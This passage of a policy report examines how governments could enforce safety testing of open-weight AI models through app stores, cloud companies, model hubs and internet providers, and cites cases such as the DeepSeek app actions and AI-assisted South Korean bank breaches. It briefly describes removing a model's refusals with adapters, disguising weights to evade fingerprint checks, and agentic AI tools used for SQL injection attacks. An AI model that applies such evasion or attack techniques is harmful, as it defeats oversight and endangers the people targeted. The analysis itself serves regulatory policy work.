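| Model hub | Every uploaded file, and each downloader's internet address | Downloads from its site | Mirrors, other hubs and virtual private networks (VPNs) |
| Internet provider | Which site a customer visits and how much data moves | The whole site | VPNs |

### App stores

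Before Apple or Google lists a chatbot app, it can examine the app's code and check who the developer is. But the model usually runs on a remote server, and the developer can replace it without changing the app. A store could ask for a certificate number and look it up in a public register, but it would have to trust the developer to say which model the app was using. An app sold as a homework helper could send every question to DeepSeek without the store's knowledge.

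China has used app stores in roughly this way. In August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store and told their developers they needed an official licence. In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration told apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use.

The EU has a lighter rule for online marketplaces. Under Article 31 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), they must make reasonable efforts to check listings at random against official databases of illegal products. Random checks of AI apps would be cheap, but they would miss most models hidden behind another name.

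### Three actions against the DeepSeek app

Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany all acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025, with different results. The Italian data protection authority's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), immediately barred two DeepSeek companies from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was addressed to DeepSeek, not to the app stores, but the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before.

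South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while it fixed its privacy problems, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune (2025). The app was removed from local app stores on February 15. People who already had it could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone, as Apostol reports in *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea*.

On April 24 the regulator announced that DeepSeek had sent users' information abroad. It recommended that the company delete the prompts it had transferred and appoint a domestic representative. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted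 some of the recommendations, revised its privacy policy and reopened downloads on April 28. The suspension had some effect, presumably because DeepSeek wanted Korean users.

Germany is the best test of what happens when a developer refuses to comply. On May 6 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of data to China lawful, stop them, or remove its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek, which has no establishment in the EU, ignored the request, according to The Edge Singapore. On June 27 the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone report such content to the company hosting it.

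Both companies refused to block the app. Six months after the notice, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection was still trying to persuade them. Her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, describes the next steps as an internal complaint to the two companies and then possibly an out-of-court dispute procedure.

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks she used the wrong tool. He argues, as summarised in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, that an Article 16 notice only makes the platform aware of an allegation and leaves it to judge a complicated dispute, without compelling it to remove anything. He also doubts the allegation, because under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users isn't making a "transfer". For uncooperative companies with no European base, he would use a binding order under Article 9 of the DSA, which the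 recipient can appeal.

A testing requirement would avoid part of this problem, because Apple's lawyers would have little room to dispute whether a model appears in a government register, whereas they could reasonably disagree with Berlin about what counts as a transfer.

All three actions concerned personal data, and none of the regulators asked whether DeepSeek's model could help someone make a weapon. The actions also didn't restrict the downloadable weights. Microsoft and other American companies were already hosting DeepSeek's R1 on their own servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). A company in Berlin that did the same wouldn't send any data to DeepSeek, so the commissioner's objection wouldn't apply to it.

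### The TikTok law

The United States has put much heavier pressure on intermediaries. Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024 to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. The Act forbids app stores to distribute or update a covered app and forbids hosting companies to help, but it doesn't penalize individual users (notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*, 2024). Hosting includes storing files, renting out cloud servers and running the domain name servers that direct browsers to a website.

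An intermediary that breaks the law can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who reached the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025, two days before the ban took effect, and no justice dissented. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It treated the Act as content-neutral because the government wanted to stop China from collecting users' data, whatever the videos were about. The government therefore only had to show that the Act served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

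This reasoning would only partly support a testing requirement, and the Court itself stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. The Court viewed the ban more favorably because it was conditional, since TikTok could continue if ByteDance sold it, and a certificate is also a condition that a developer can meet. But weights on an American server don't send data to China, so the government would need another justification. The Court also noted that TikTok couldn't escape the Act by changing its speech, whereas a developer could pass a safety test by changing what its model writes. If a court considered that output speech, it might treat the test as a rule about content and demand a much stronger justification.

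The threat of penalties worked at once. TikTok shut down its service for American users on the evening of January 18. It came back the next day, but Apple and Google kept it out of their stores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

The government then stopped enforcing the law. On January 20 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to act for 75 days, and Apple and Google restored TikTok in February after receiving assurances from the department. He later extended the delay several times. In the letters dated April 5 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), the department told companies that they had broken no law by serving TikTok. In its letters to Apple and Google, it also gave up any claims against them. Lawfare lists ten companies that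 received letters, including Amazon, Oracle, the television maker LG and the phone company T-Mobile, which gives an idea of how many businesses are involved in getting one app to its users.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, considers these promises legally weak and doubts that they would bind a later administration. The government has said it has five years to bring a case, so a company that relied on the promises in 2025 could in theory face a claim until 2030.

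The sale of TikTok's American business closed on January 22, 2026, a year after the ban took effect. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX together own 45% of the new American company, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance's global business still manages advertising and e-commerce on the American platform, and ABC 17 News reports that doubts remain about whether the deal resolves the security concerns. Apple and Google would probably obey a similar law on untested AI models, but it is less certain that a president would enforce one against a popular model during trade talks with China.

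The existing Act would reach few AI models. It names ByteDance, so it could cover a chatbot that ByteDance operates. For other companies, the president can designate an app only if it has over a million monthly users and lets them see content made by other users, which excludes an ordinary chatbot. The procedure is also slow. The president must report to Congress at least 30 days before designating an app, and the ban starts 270 days after the designation. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to the much stronger GLM-5.3 in about two months, so most people would have moved on to a newer model long before a 300-day procedure finished.

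### Cloud companies

A cloud company that sells access to a model chooses and installs the weights itself, so it knows exactly what it is running. By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sold access to Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's. Customers typically pay by the token, and the Chinese developer doesn't receive their requests. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek, whereas Moonshot wants a share of what large companies earn from its K3 model.

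None of the three American companies appears to have publicly withdrawn a Chinese model over its safety or origin, though all three routinely retire older models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company barred its employees from using the DeepSeek app and had kept it out of its own app store. Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model at the time, which was consistent with those restrictions because Smith's concern was where the app sent its data.

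A certificate check would be easiest where a cloud company runs the model as a service. The company could compare the hash of the model's weights with the one on the certificate before opening the service. If nobody had tested the model, the company could submit the weights for testing. It might also get a certificate for the model combined with its own filters, but that would be little evidence about the safety of the same weights when downloaded without those filters.

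Cloud companies know much less about customers who rent machines and install their own software. They can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. They normally don't look at customers' files, which customers can encrypt. A customer running K3 could have the same bill as one running a weather simulation.

Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would fill only part of this gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule.

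Even if it had, the rule would have targeted foreigners training models on American machines, so an American company running an untested Chinese model would not have triggered a report. A version that enforced testing would have to cover domestic customers and make cloud companies ask what models customers run as well as who they are. For example, anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model could have to declare the model and its certificate number. Airbnb would probably answer truthfully, since a false statement could bring penalties, but a criminal with a stolen credit card would name a certified model whatever they were running.

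### Services that route requests

OpenRouter and similar services pass a software developer's request to one of many companies that run the chosen model. The routing company knows which model the developer requested and which host received the request, so it could remove an uncertified model from its list of models in minutes. It could also send requests only to hosts in countries that enforce the same rule.

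But the router doesn't have the weights, so it can't calculate their hash. Hosts often compress a model to run it more cheaply, and the compressed version may behave differently. In 2025 Moonshot published a tool for comparing other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with its own, after finding that some made noticeably more mistakes when calling outside software. A router would therefore need each host to state which version it runs, and someone would have to check those statements, perhaps by sending the same test questions to every host.

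If a router drops a model, its users can open accounts with the host, often on the same day. The main duty is therefore better placed on the host, and the router could be responsible for using only hosts that comply. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) lists the repackaging of Chinese models as one subject of the investigation, so Congress may eventually know more about how many companies do this.

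### Model hubs

A hub such as Hugging Face is the only intermediary that handles a model's weights before most other companies get them, and it has several ways to control downloads.

With a gated download, users must log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before they can download the files. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. On Hugging Face the developer decides whether to gate a model, so a government that wanted untested models gated would have to require the hub to do it. Gating doesn't stop approved users from passing the files on. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights as a torrent, which lets people copy files directly from one another.

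A hub can also refuse downloads from a particular country, inferring each user's location from their internet address. Hugging Face could then withhold an untested model from Britain while offering it in Brazil. A British user could get round the block in a few minutes with a VPN, or download a copy that someone had uploaded under another name.

File fingerprints, or hashes, are meant to catch such copies. Hugging Face already calculates a hash for every large file, so comparing uploads with a list of certified or prohibited models would take little extra work. But any change to a file, even converting it to another format, changes its hash. A list of prohibited hashes would therefore catch only exact copies, while allowing only certified hashes would block thousands of harmless derivatives.

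An adapter can also change a model's behaviour without altering the certified file. It is a small extra file that adjusts the model's calculations as it runs. Someone could publish an adapter that removes a certified model's refusals, and the model's hash would stay the same. TechRepublic advises companies to record the adapters they use as well as the models, and a hub would have to check both.

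Hubs could use a looser fingerprint. If *w* and *v* are the long lists of numbers that make up two models of the same design, one measure of their similarity is

similarity = (*w* · *v*) ÷ (|*w*| × |*v*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line adjusts for the lists' overall size. Identical models score 1, and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999, so the hub would easily recognise the copy.

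Someone who wants to avoid detection can reorder a model's internal units, along with their connections, without changing its answers. This moves the model's weights to different positions, so their measured similarity to the original weights falls sharply. Researchers can design comparisons that ignore the order, though evaders can then look for other disguises.

This kind of fingerprint can also show which model an upload was derived from, but not whether the upload is dangerous. A version of Qwen adapted to translate Swahili and one with its refusals removed could both score 0.999. The House committee is worried about the second kind, and saw a demonstration of "uncensored" models that extremists increasingly use. To tell the two apart, a hub would have to run at least a short safety test on each derivative. It could limit testing to popular uploads, or to those whose descriptions say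 they refuse nothing.

In June 2022, Hugging Face chose to disable downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, although no law required it to. Copies remained available elsewhere.

### Internet providers

Internet providers are in the worst position to check certificates. The connection to a hub is encrypted, so a provider can usually see that a customer is visiting Hugging Face but not which model they are downloading. At half a byte per parameter, K3 would be about 1.4 terabytes. A provider might notice a transfer that large, but it could just as well be a company's backup.

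An internet provider could enforce the requirement only by following a government list of sites to block. To stop one model on Hugging Face, it would have to block the entire site, including the many models that nobody objects to. Narrower blocks can also go wrong. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football broadcasts mistakenly cut off part of Google Drive for several hours. Blocking by internet providers makes more sense for a website that offers little except untested models, though VPN users would still be able to reach it.

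### Objections to using intermediaries

Critics of enforcement through intermediaries usually object that it lets private companies decide what is lawful. The Berlin case partly supports this, since Apple and Google had to judge a question of European privacy law that specialists dispute. They kept the app, but large penalties would encourage companies to remove anything of doubtful legality. Under the TikTok law's formula, an app store that distributed an uncertified chatbot to 100,000 Americans could owe $500 million. Eric Goldman's *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* predicts that the Court's decision will lead to more online censorship. A government with the power to remove untested models could also be tempted to remove politically inconvenient ones.

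A public register of certified models would reduce the companies' discretion, as would binding orders that a company or developer could challenge in court. In the EU, lawmakers would have to take account of Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, which rules out any general obligation for hosting companies to monitor what they store. A duty to inspect every upload for resemblance to an untested model might conflict with Article 8, but an order to remove a specific model probably wouldn't.

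Small hosts would find the duty harder than Microsoft would. A three-person company that runs open models for local businesses has no compliance department, and a penalty of $5,000 a user could bankrupt it even if it had only a few hundred customers. The government could provide a free tool that checks hashes, start with warnings, and require only large hubs to do the harder search for modified copies. The DSA already exempts small platforms from some of its duties, including the internal complaint system that Berlin planned to use against Apple and Google. But a generous exemption would give hosts of untested models a reason to stay small or split up.

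Some of the traffic would also move abroad. Alibaba runs its own hub, ModelScope, and a Chinese developer that didn't want its model tested could publish there instead of on Hugging Face. The TikTok law applies only to services carried out within American borders, so a similar law might not cover a hub with all its servers in China. The American government would then lose the help of a cooperative company that can answer questions about a model's downloads and respond to an order within hours. Airbnb's lawyers would probably still object to an uncertified model from ModelScope, particularly if the law also penalised companies that used one commercially.

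## Do downloadable weights make a testing requirement unenforceable?

A cloud company or model hub can refuse to supply an untested model, but it can't do anything about copies people already have. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a testing requirement is largely unenforceable against determined criminals and foreign states. It can mostly still be enforced against companies, which have to answer to regulators, and for the very largest models, which few people can run on their own machines, although some critics conclude that publishing the weights makes it unenforceable altogether.

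### Why published weights are hard to control

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, because the developer has no complete list of who copied them. If testers discovered in December that Kimi K3 could help someone make a biological weapon, the people who downloaded it in July could still use it.

People can also modify a downloaded copy after the model has been tested. Removing the trained refusals costs very little compared with training the model, so the certified version may not be the one criminals use. Testers can allow for missing refusals, but they can't measure abilities that someone adds later.

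The weights also remain available in other countries. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once models are freely available, restrictions on American developers are unlikely to keep similar capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. A British or Korean testing requirement would have the same weakness.

A government can't keep a published model from everyone, but a testing requirement can still be worth having if it changes what most users do. Its value therefore depends on who the users are, what hardware they need and which harms the test is meant to prevent.

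### What the House investigation found

The best public evidence on tracing comes from the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report*, which the chairmen of two House committees published on November 20, 2026. The chairmen wanted to know where the Chinese models in American products came from, how companies acquired them, and whether American companies had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

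The committees began in April by writing to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. They collected documents and internal evaluation records, and all three companies briefed committee staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists classified briefings, talks with AI developers and security executives, and closed meetings with agencies and academics.

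Anysphere is the clearest case of hidden use. It built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. IANS reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Airbnb's use was even less visible. Besides the assistant for guests and hosts, it has a version of Qwen that customers never see, which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

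DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. To count the models it relied on, the company included only those that had cost at least $5,000 to run, which left 25 families. One of them could take six months to replace, but DoorDash said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which weakens the chairmen's comparison to Huawei equipment.

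The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The first claim is well supported, since Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But the three companies in the report, which it calls "illustrative, not exhaustive", can't show how much use remains hidden.

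The investigation also suggests that companies are easier to trace than the chairmen imply. When Congress asked, all three companies could name the models they used, because their engineers had chosen them and somebody was paying for the computers. Until then, the companies had no duty to tell anyone. A regulator with the power to ask every large company the same questions could learn a lot without forensic work, although the process was slow in this case, taking seven months for three companies.

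Several of the report's 12 recommendations would create such a duty. The chairmen propose a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. Bot Mutiny mentions a narrow waiver process for the chairmen's proposed ban on federal use. With these measures, officials would know what to test and where it was running. But the chairmen are more interested in where a model comes from than in how dangerous it is, and their measures wouldn't require every powerful model to pass a test.

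### How much hardware a model needs

A downloaded file is useless to someone who can't run it. The main limit is memory, because a computer needs quick access to all of a model's weights. The memory they take up is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Users can compress the weights to 8 or 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, or half a byte, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes.

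| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Minimum hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Ten 141 GB accelerators |
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB | Three 141 GB accelerators |
| A 30-billion-parameter model | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| A 7-billion-parameter model | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |

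An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. Nvidia's H200, which is common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes, which leaves only ten gigabytes for working memory once K3's weights are loaded. That is far too little for long tasks, because working memory grows with the amount of text the model is tracking. Data-centre servers usually contain eight accelerators, so someone running K3 would probably use two servers. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 850 gigabytes of working memory.

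A patient user can get by with less. K3 probably doesn't use all its parameters for each token. If it uses the same share as DeepSeek's V3, about 154 billion, the computer has to read 77 gigabytes of weights to produce one token. A large server without any accelerators might read 500 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory. It could then produce at most

500 ÷ 77 ≈ 6.5 tokens per second

At that speed, a million tokens would take about 43 hours. This is too slow for a chatbot with thousands of customers, but it might be fast enough for a criminal who can leave an attack running over a weekend.

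### Who would obey the rule

A large company can easily afford the hardware for K3, but it is also the user most likely to comply. It has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, and an employee who knew about an illegal model could report it. Because K3 is so large, few organisations will run it themselves, so most of its lawful use will pass through cloud companies and large firms that a government can find.

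Start-ups mostly buy access to large models from a host, since a three-person company has little reason to rent sixteen accelerators around the clock when it can pay by the token. A rule on hosts would therefore affect most start-ups that use K3. It wouldn't affect a start-up that runs a 30-billion-parameter model on a machine in its office, but an investor or a large customer might well ask whether the model had a certificate.

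It is almost impossible to supervise hobbyists who run models on gaming computers. The government would have to inspect private machines, which would be far out of proportion to the risk most hobbyists pose. A sensible rule would leave hobbyists alone and exempt small models unless tests showed those models to be unusually dangerous.

Criminals can rent the hardware instead of buying it. If an H200 costs $3 an hour to rent (an assumed price, since rates vary a lot), sixteen cost $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. That price probably keeps out more careless amateurs than professionals, since a gang that expects to steal millions can afford it. A criminal can also pay a foreign host for access, or choose a smaller model that is good enough for the job.

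A foreign state can buy all the machines it needs and ignore the rule. The House report describes a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's technology. According to IANS, another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. No American or European testing requirement would affect either project. Keeping the weights private wouldn't either, because the models come from companies under Chinese jurisdiction.

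### Why model size will offer less protection

The hardware barrier to running K3 is high in late 2026, but it falls as developers learn to do more with smaller models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming card performed about as well on benchmarks as the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. K3 was near the top of industry benchmarks in July 2026. If that lag held, a gaming card could run a model with similar scores by the middle of 2027.

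Compression alone would not fit K3 onto a card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits with some room to work. K3 has 70 times as many. Somebody would have to train a new, smaller model, perhaps on K3's answers. Small models often do better on benchmarks than in long, unfamiliar tasks, and they store fewer facts, so they might take longer to match K3's hacking skills than its exam scores. Chinese developers still have a strong reason to try, since Stanford HAI found that they prioritize efficient models that people can use flexibly on many kinds of hardware.

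A regulator can't safely assume that a dangerous model will stay in data centres. If it exempts models below a certain size, it will need to lower that limit as small models improve, or judge models by ability instead of size from the start.

The most capable Chinese models may also stop being downloadable. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts this, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. DeepSeek's new release policy allows for the same outcome. New models would then be easier for foreign governments to block but harder to examine. Copies of K3 and GLM-5.3 would remain in circulation either way.

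### The South Korean bank breaches

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial companies and stole customers' data. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*). The stolen Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

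*South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) gave an early count of at least seven institutions and 68,000 people affected. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reported that by October 22, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies and the exposure of about 100,000 people's information. The later count may include incidents unrelated to this attacker.

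The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to a server running ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI agents to look for security holes and is meant for testing one's own defences. ARTEX needs a language model to make its decisions, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a closed American model, in sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The attacker also asked Claude to find Telegram groups where people sell Korean data.

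CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The chat logs contained details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong, but CrowdStrike couldn't firmly connect them to the attacker. Nobody had been charged as of October 8, according to *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon asked what the AI had made possible, Meyers answered, "All of it." The AI found weaknesses in websites and carried out SQL injection, an old technique that tricks a website into passing the attacker's commands to its database. Meyers also blamed the banks for neglecting supporting systems, such as those for employees and loan brokers. The attacker got in through these systems and did not need to break into the core banking platforms.

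This is good evidence that open-weight models already help people commit serious crimes, but weaker evidence that the attack depended on the weights being public. Coker doesn't specify whether the attacker ran V4.1-Flash privately or sent requests to a hosted service. If DeepSeek or another company was hosting the model, it could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account. The attacker also had access to closed American tools, whose providers evidently didn't stop the campaign in time.

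A Korean ban wouldn't have stopped an attacker abroad, and a test before DeepSeek published the weights might not have helped either. In Concordia's assessment, DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. If V4.1-Flash is no better at hacking, it would pass any test that failed only models with hacking abilities close to the best. But combined with ARTEX, it was good enough to attack a poorly protected loan service.

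Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software around a model that lets it run programs and act by itself. Testers should therefore test a model with the best free harnesses, and test it again when better ones appear. K3's success against a weakly defended simulated network in July was a more useful warning to the banks than its ranking below the American models.

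This combination had other victims besides the banks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets. "Panda" is CrowdStrike's label for groups it links to China. Such a group could presumably get a model from a Chinese company even if the public couldn't download it.

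### Finding out which model is inside

A company that wants to obey the law could answer most of the regulator's questions with an AI bill of materials. This list could include the base model and its version, the hash of the original weights, any later training, and the test certificate. Software companies already make similar lists of the open-source components in their programs so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. If testers found a backdoor in a version of Qwen, Airbnb could look up every place where it used that version.

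The rule needs a threshold, or companies will have to record every model an engineer tries for an afternoon. Purchase prices won't work because the models are often free. DoorDash's $5,000 in running costs is a better measure, since companies must still pay for computing power and already have the bills. The figure could be higher for small firms. A duty to use only certified models could start at the same threshold, which would exempt experiments and cover products with many customers.

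A company could lie about its models, so inspectors need a way to check. The methods are already quite good when inspectors can obtain the weights. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that started from different numbers have different patterns in their weights even if they learned from the same text. In 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University used this to compare all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. They also developed a test that works when someone has rearranged a model's internal parts or retrained one of its layers from scratch. The test could also show which pieces of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

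Inspectors who can only send questions to a product have more difficulty telling whether its model derives from another. In 2025, Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena proposed giving two models the same prompts and comparing the next words they choose. If the models agree much more often than unrelated models do, one probably derives from the other. In trials with more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives.

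Those results are strong enough to justify a letter asking the company which model it uses, but not a fine. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 products, of which 50 secretly contain a prohibited model. A method that catches 85% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would flag about 43 products correctly and about 29 wrongly. The trials also used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so the method may work differently on a model the size of K3. A product's filters and hidden instructions could also change its answers.

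Neither method would reliably catch a new model that somebody trained on K3's answers. This matters less for a safety test than for a ban on Chinese technology, because the regulator can test the new model for dangerous abilities regardless of how it was trained.

### What a short delay can achieve

The best time to test an open-weight model is while it is available only as a hosted service, as K3 was for eleven days, because the developer can still withhold the weights if testers find something alarming.

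Even if the developer publishes the weights anyway, defenders gain time to prepare. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. During those months, defenders with access to the closed models can look for flaws that open models will soon be able to exploit. Holding the weights back for another month would lengthen this period by a seventh to a quarter. The extra month could be enough for a software company to fix flaws it already knows about.

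But a warning helps only if someone acts on it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about two weeks before the public learned of the Korean breaches. The weaknesses Meyers describes were basic, and the banks presumably had much longer than two weeks to fix them.

### The cost of keeping models out

Restrictions mainly burden the people who obey them. The American technology industry made this argument in two open letters in July 2026, both quoted by the Atlantic Council. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first on July 22, warning that denying start-ups access to foreign open models would "function as a tax on intelligence", because rivals abroad could keep using them. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies followed on July 24 with a letter that called openness possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

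The signatories have obvious interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to people who use them. The first letter's figure of nearly half of founders using open-weight models comes from Y Combinator's own network and covers models from every country. Still, the concern is reasonable, because a start-up that had to give up Chinese models would often end up with a worse model or pay more. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, with six Chinese models ahead of it.

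A testing requirement is much less burdensome than a ban, but the delay still matters because the field moves so fast. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on the 31st day, so an American company that waited for it would have had the model for four weeks before a much better one appeared. The company would then have had to wait for an assessment of GLM-5.3. Temporary approval could reduce this burden, for example by letting companies use a new model internally until testing finished.

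Some testing delays could also make people less safe. Hugging Face used a downloaded model, GLM-5.2, to investigate its break-in when American models refused to help, so it didn't need another company's permission during the emergency. If the law had prohibited GLM-5.2 until its test was complete, Hugging Face might have had to either risk a fine by using it or rely on the models that refused.

Hall reports that some closed providers give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models fill part of this gap. After the breaches, South Korea's regulators also came to see AI as useful to defenders. Lee reports that they are considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services to find weaknesses. An open-weight model could do some of that work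 inside a separated network.

A testing requirement should therefore have an exemption for security research and emergencies. The exemption would reduce safety only slightly, because criminals who would pose as researchers to use it can already get the weights without it. It would also spare companies like Hugging Face from having to break the law.

### Can a rule that many people evade still reduce risk?

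Supporters of testing reply that laws rarely stop everyone. Speed limits save lives although many drivers break them. This is a good reply when the harm is spread over many users, because each user who complies reduces it a little. It is weaker when a few determined people cause most of the harm, since they are the least likely to comply.

Suppose that a testing requirement stops 80% of companies from using models that fail, but only 10% of criminals. If companies' ordinary use accounts for 60% of the expected harm, through insecure code or agents that outsiders can hijack, the rule removes

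0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

or about half of the harm. If criminals account for 90% of it, the rule removes only 17%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. They do show why people who worry about hidden flaws in business software can reasonably support a rule that people who worry about hackers consider almost useless.

Biological weapons are harder to judge this way, because one success could be a catastrophe. Imagine 1,000 people who each have a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with a particular model. The chance that at least one succeeds is

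1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If a rule keeps the model from 900 of the 1,000 attackers, the chance falls to about 10%. That reduction would be very valuable even though 100 attackers would still have the model.

The 900 who give up are unlikely to be a random selection. A rule on hubs and cloud companies would mostly discourage people who lack the skill to find another copy, and many of them would also have struggled to make a weapon. If the remaining 100 each had a one in 200 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would still be about 39%. AI also lowers the first barrier, since a chatbot can explain how to rent a server and install a model. The Korean attacker, whom Meyers considered relatively unskilled, had set up ARTEX, several models and a server in Hong Kong.

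The requirement would therefore work best against ordinary business risks and least well against the catastrophic misuse that often motivates it. To prevent that misuse, a government would gain far more by persuading the developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private than by pursuing copies after release.

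## Could countries accept each other's test results?

If every country tested every powerful model itself, a developer would have to satisfy dozens of agencies before each release, and many of those agencies would lack the staff to test properly. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or certificates instead of repeating the tests. Governments already do this for products such as medicines and firewalls. AI institutes have tested several models together, but no published agreement appears to let a pass in one country count as a pass in another.

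### What a country can agree to accept

Recognition can mean anything from reading a foreign report to letting a foreign regulator's rules replace one's own.

| Form | What country B accepts from country A | What B keeps for itself | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared results | Information | The standard, the test and the decision | Joint exercises by AI institutes |
| Foreign tests against B's standard | The laboratory's measurements | The standard and the decision | Chinese laboratories that test toys for the American market |
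| Foreign certificates | A finding that a product meets a standard both countries use | The choice of which products need a certificate | Common Criteria certificates for security products |
| Equivalent standards | A's own rules, and A's finding that a product meets them | The power to end the arrangement | The EU's agreement with Israel on medicines |

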